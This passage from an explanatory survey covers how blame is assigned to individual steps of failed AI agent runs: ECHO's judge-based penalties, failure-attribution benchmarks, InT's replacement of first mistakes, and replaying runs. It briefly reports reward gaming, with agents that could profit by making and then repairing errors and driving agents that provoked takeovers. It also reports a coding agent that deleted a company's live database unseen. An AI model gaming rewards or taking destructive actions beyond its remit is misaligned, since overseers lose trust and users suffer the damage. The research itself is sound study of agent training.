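| 4 to 9 | Inherited consequence | 0 |
| 10 | Missed correction | −0.21 |
| 12 | Successful correction | +0.11 |

A second language model acts as judge. It first reads the whole run and proposes candidates for the faulty step. It then assesses up to eight actions separately, six from its proposals and two chosen independently to catch errors it missed. Each assessment uses only the action, the tool descriptions and the agent's history at that moment.

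This restriction keeps hindsight out of the labels. A judge that had seen the average order of 4,800 euros might call step 4 careless, although by then the agent no longer had the page about cents. If the software had kept that page in the agent's history, the error would have been visible from step 4 on, and steps 4 to 9 could count as missed corrections too.

The restriction also means that the labels measure responsibility, which can differ from cause. If the description at step 2 had not mentioned cents, step 3 would have been a reasonable guess and would get no penalty. Step 3 would still be the decisive mistake, but ECHO would do little to directly train the agent to check units before loading data, which is arguably what the manager most wants it to learn.

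### From labels to training signals

The adjustments in the table follow from ECHO's published settings and two assumptions about the task. Suppose it has two equally important requirements, correct amounts and correct regions, so each has a weight of 0.5. The damage to the amounts is reversible because nobody has sent the email, and ECHO halves it to 0.25. Steps 3 and 10 share this damage equally. Each gets a score of

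0.25 + 0.75 × 0.125 = 0.34,

where the first 0.25 is for the bad decision itself. The wrong amounts spread into later work, which raises the score by a quarter to 0.43, and a final scaling by 0.5 gives the penalty of 0.21.

The repair at step 12 would receive 0.27 by a similar calculation, but ECHO caps it at half the penalty for the error it repairs. Without the cap, an agent could gain by making errors and then repairing them, much as some driving agents learned to provoke takeovers. But Diao and colleagues construct an example in which training on a capped repair still makes the original error more likely, because the same network weights control both actions.

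ECHO adds these adjustments to an ordinary reward for the final result. The agent tries each task eight times, and every action in an attempt gets credit or blame according to how that attempt scored against the average of all eight. The inherited steps therefore still get credit or blame for the run's result. ECHO doesn't use a user's stop, since an automatic check scores the finished task. An engineer who wanted to use one could show the judge the manager's complaint during its first reading, but would have to withhold it when the judge assesses the individual steps.

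Diao and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 92 simulated customer-service tasks. At each size, ECHO scored highest on five of six benchmarks. On the benchmark related to the training tasks, it raised the larger model's score from 26.4% to 40.6%, though a rival method reached 40.2%. The rivals used different training data, so it is more informative to compare ways of assigning blame within the same set-up. ECHO scored 9.5 percentage points higher than training on the final reward alone and 2.8 points higher than penalizing only the first error. On a second benchmark, the closest alternative was penalizing every error, which scored 4.4 points lower than ECHO.

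Most of the gain over the final reward seems to come from assigning blame step by step at all, and a smaller part from dividing it carefully. Removing the restriction on what the judge sees did more harm than removing any of the other three components tested.

### How often automated methods find the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurement of how well methods find the faulty step. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the decisive error, defined as an action that, if replaced with a correct one, would have turned failure into success. The best method identified the exact step in 14.2% of runs.

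Results have improved since. *FALAT* (2026) traces how steps depend on one another and reaches 46.0% on the automatically generated runs, which have at most ten steps. It reaches 29.1% on the longer, hand-crafted runs, compared with 18.9% for the best language model working alone. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent benefit from larger models, so a stronger model may not be enough to close the gap.

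Models often come close to the faulty step without naming it exactly. In *DeFA* (2026), one model that checked each run step by step named the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When runs and came within three steps in 60.9%. Coming within three steps is a loose standard, because a random guess would meet it 58% of the time in a ten-step run. For the sales report, an answer of step 6 would count as close, but the action there was correct and only its input was wrong.

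Long runs are difficult for people too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators marked the critical error in 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. The critical errors often came in the middle or later part of a run, so methods that give extra weight to early steps, such as *StepFinder* (2026), call for caution. However, *StepFinder* outperformed methods based on language models on Who&When.

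A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids human labels. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, but planted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of one agent in a text game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was 99.7% accurate.

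Xu and Gao trained judges on these runs. The judges scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in reasoning after the error. Three general-purpose models without this training scored 56% to 59%, and the two that were given the same test lost at most 9 points. An engineer who plants errors to test a learner should therefore check that nothing but the error itself identifies the planted step.

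Xu and Gao also tested methods on natural failures, which agents had produced on their own. A simple classifier that read one step at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. There were only 55 natural failures, but the difference between the two methods on them is too large to be due to chance. Higher scores on planted errors are thus a poor guide to how well a method will work on real logs.

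### Replacing the first mistake

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model find its own first mistake and write a better step to replace it. They call the new step an intervention, though no person intervenes. The tasks were mathematics problems, each with a written reference solution.

After a wrong answer, the model compares its solution with the reference solution, lists the faulty steps by number and writes a replacement for the first one. The researchers discard replacements that reveal the final answer. They then train the model to reproduce its own correct steps up to the first error, followed by the replacement. Afterwards, they apply ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

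To see whether the replacements helped, they took 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts and let it continue from different points:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| After the original wrong step | 29 | 0.07% |
| Just before the wrong step | 31 | 0.07% |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
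| After a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

Restarting the model from just before the mistake made almost no difference, because it usually went wrong again. Replacing the faulty step helped, and the replacement was much better when the model could consult the reference solution. After the full training, a 4-billion-parameter model gained nearly 14% on a benchmark of olympiad-level problems.

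For the sales report, the method would keep steps 1 and 2 and replace step 3 with a program that divides by 100. Copying only what happened after the stop, as HG-DAgger does, would teach the agent to repair a finished report. InT supplies the earlier action, but it needs something to compare with, such as a correct program from a previous month. The manager's remark that the totals are a hundred times too high is a weaker substitute, but it is probably enough in this case.

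InT corrects only the first error, on the reasonable assumption that later ones often follow from it. The agent would therefore learn nothing about step 10, where it ignored an implausible average. ECHO penalises that step, which matters when the agent makes a different early mistake next time.

### Human stops and failed outcomes

Most research on finding faulty steps starts from failed tasks, while most data on people stopping agents doesn't label the faulty step. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) comes closest to combining the two. It treats a moment when a supervisor has to step in, such as when an agent asks a question whose answer it already has, as a marker of where the model went wrong. But the researchers created these moments in the laboratory rather than taking them from users' logs.

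| Source | Sign that something went wrong | Who or what identifies the step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic; Baumann and colleagues | Real users' interruptions | Nobody |
| Tang and colleagues | Real developers' objections | Nobody, though a language model names a type of cause |
| *Human Interventions as Labels* | Interventions staged in a laboratory | The design of the experiment |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failed tasks | Human annotators |
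| Diao and colleagues | Automatic scores for finished tasks | A language model |
| Yang and colleagues | Wrong final answers | The same model, with a reference solution |

The published accuracy figures may not hold for a run that a user cut short. The judge would have less to read because the run has no ending, but the user's complaint might narrow the search for the faulty step. Existing simulations can't easily settle this. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real coding sessions into repeatable tests, but its simulated user can't interrupt the agent during a turn.

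### Cheap replay and long chains

An engineer can often log a software agent's every input and output and restart a run from a saved copy of the files and database, which is harder to do with a car or robot. Rerunning the sales report from step 3 with the amounts divided by 100 would correct every later figure. Rerunning it from step 10 with an instruction to investigate the average would also save the report, just as a firm correction at step 50 would have saved the drifting car.

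Diao and colleagues point out that a failed run with two errors looks the same whether either error alone would have caused the failure or both were needed, so a single log cannot show whether both repairs were necessary. Repairing one error at a time and rerunning the agent distinguishes these cases. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues use such replays, along with planted errors, to label failed runs automatically. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could run code in an isolated copy of the system reached near-human agreement, but it decided only whether the agent or the task was at fault, not which step was faulty.

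Replaying a run works less well when the agent acts on the outside world. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents, including one in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and the founder found out only afterwards. Engineers can replay a payment or an email only against a stand-in for the real service, and a website may have changed since the original run. A language model's output also varies, so engineers have to repeat each restart several times.

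The main disadvantage is that a software agent's later steps often depend on a long chain of earlier ones. The drifting car's error is gone once the car is back in the middle of its lane, but after the agent's loading program is corrected, the cleaned table, regional totals, chart and report all stay wrong until the agent rebuilds them. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested interruptions at four points in simulated web tasks, with the user changing the request each time. Smaller models did worse when interrupted late, while large ones did best then, apparently because they could reuse more of their earlier work.

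An engineer can also use the dependencies to trace the error back. The wrong regional totals came from step 7, which used the output of step 6, which used the output of step 5, and so on back to step 3. This rules out the chart and the comparison with August as the origin but leaves five candidates, four of which correctly processed the numbers they received. To identify step 3 as the faulty one, someone still has to check the loading program against the table's description, which the agent last saw at step 2.
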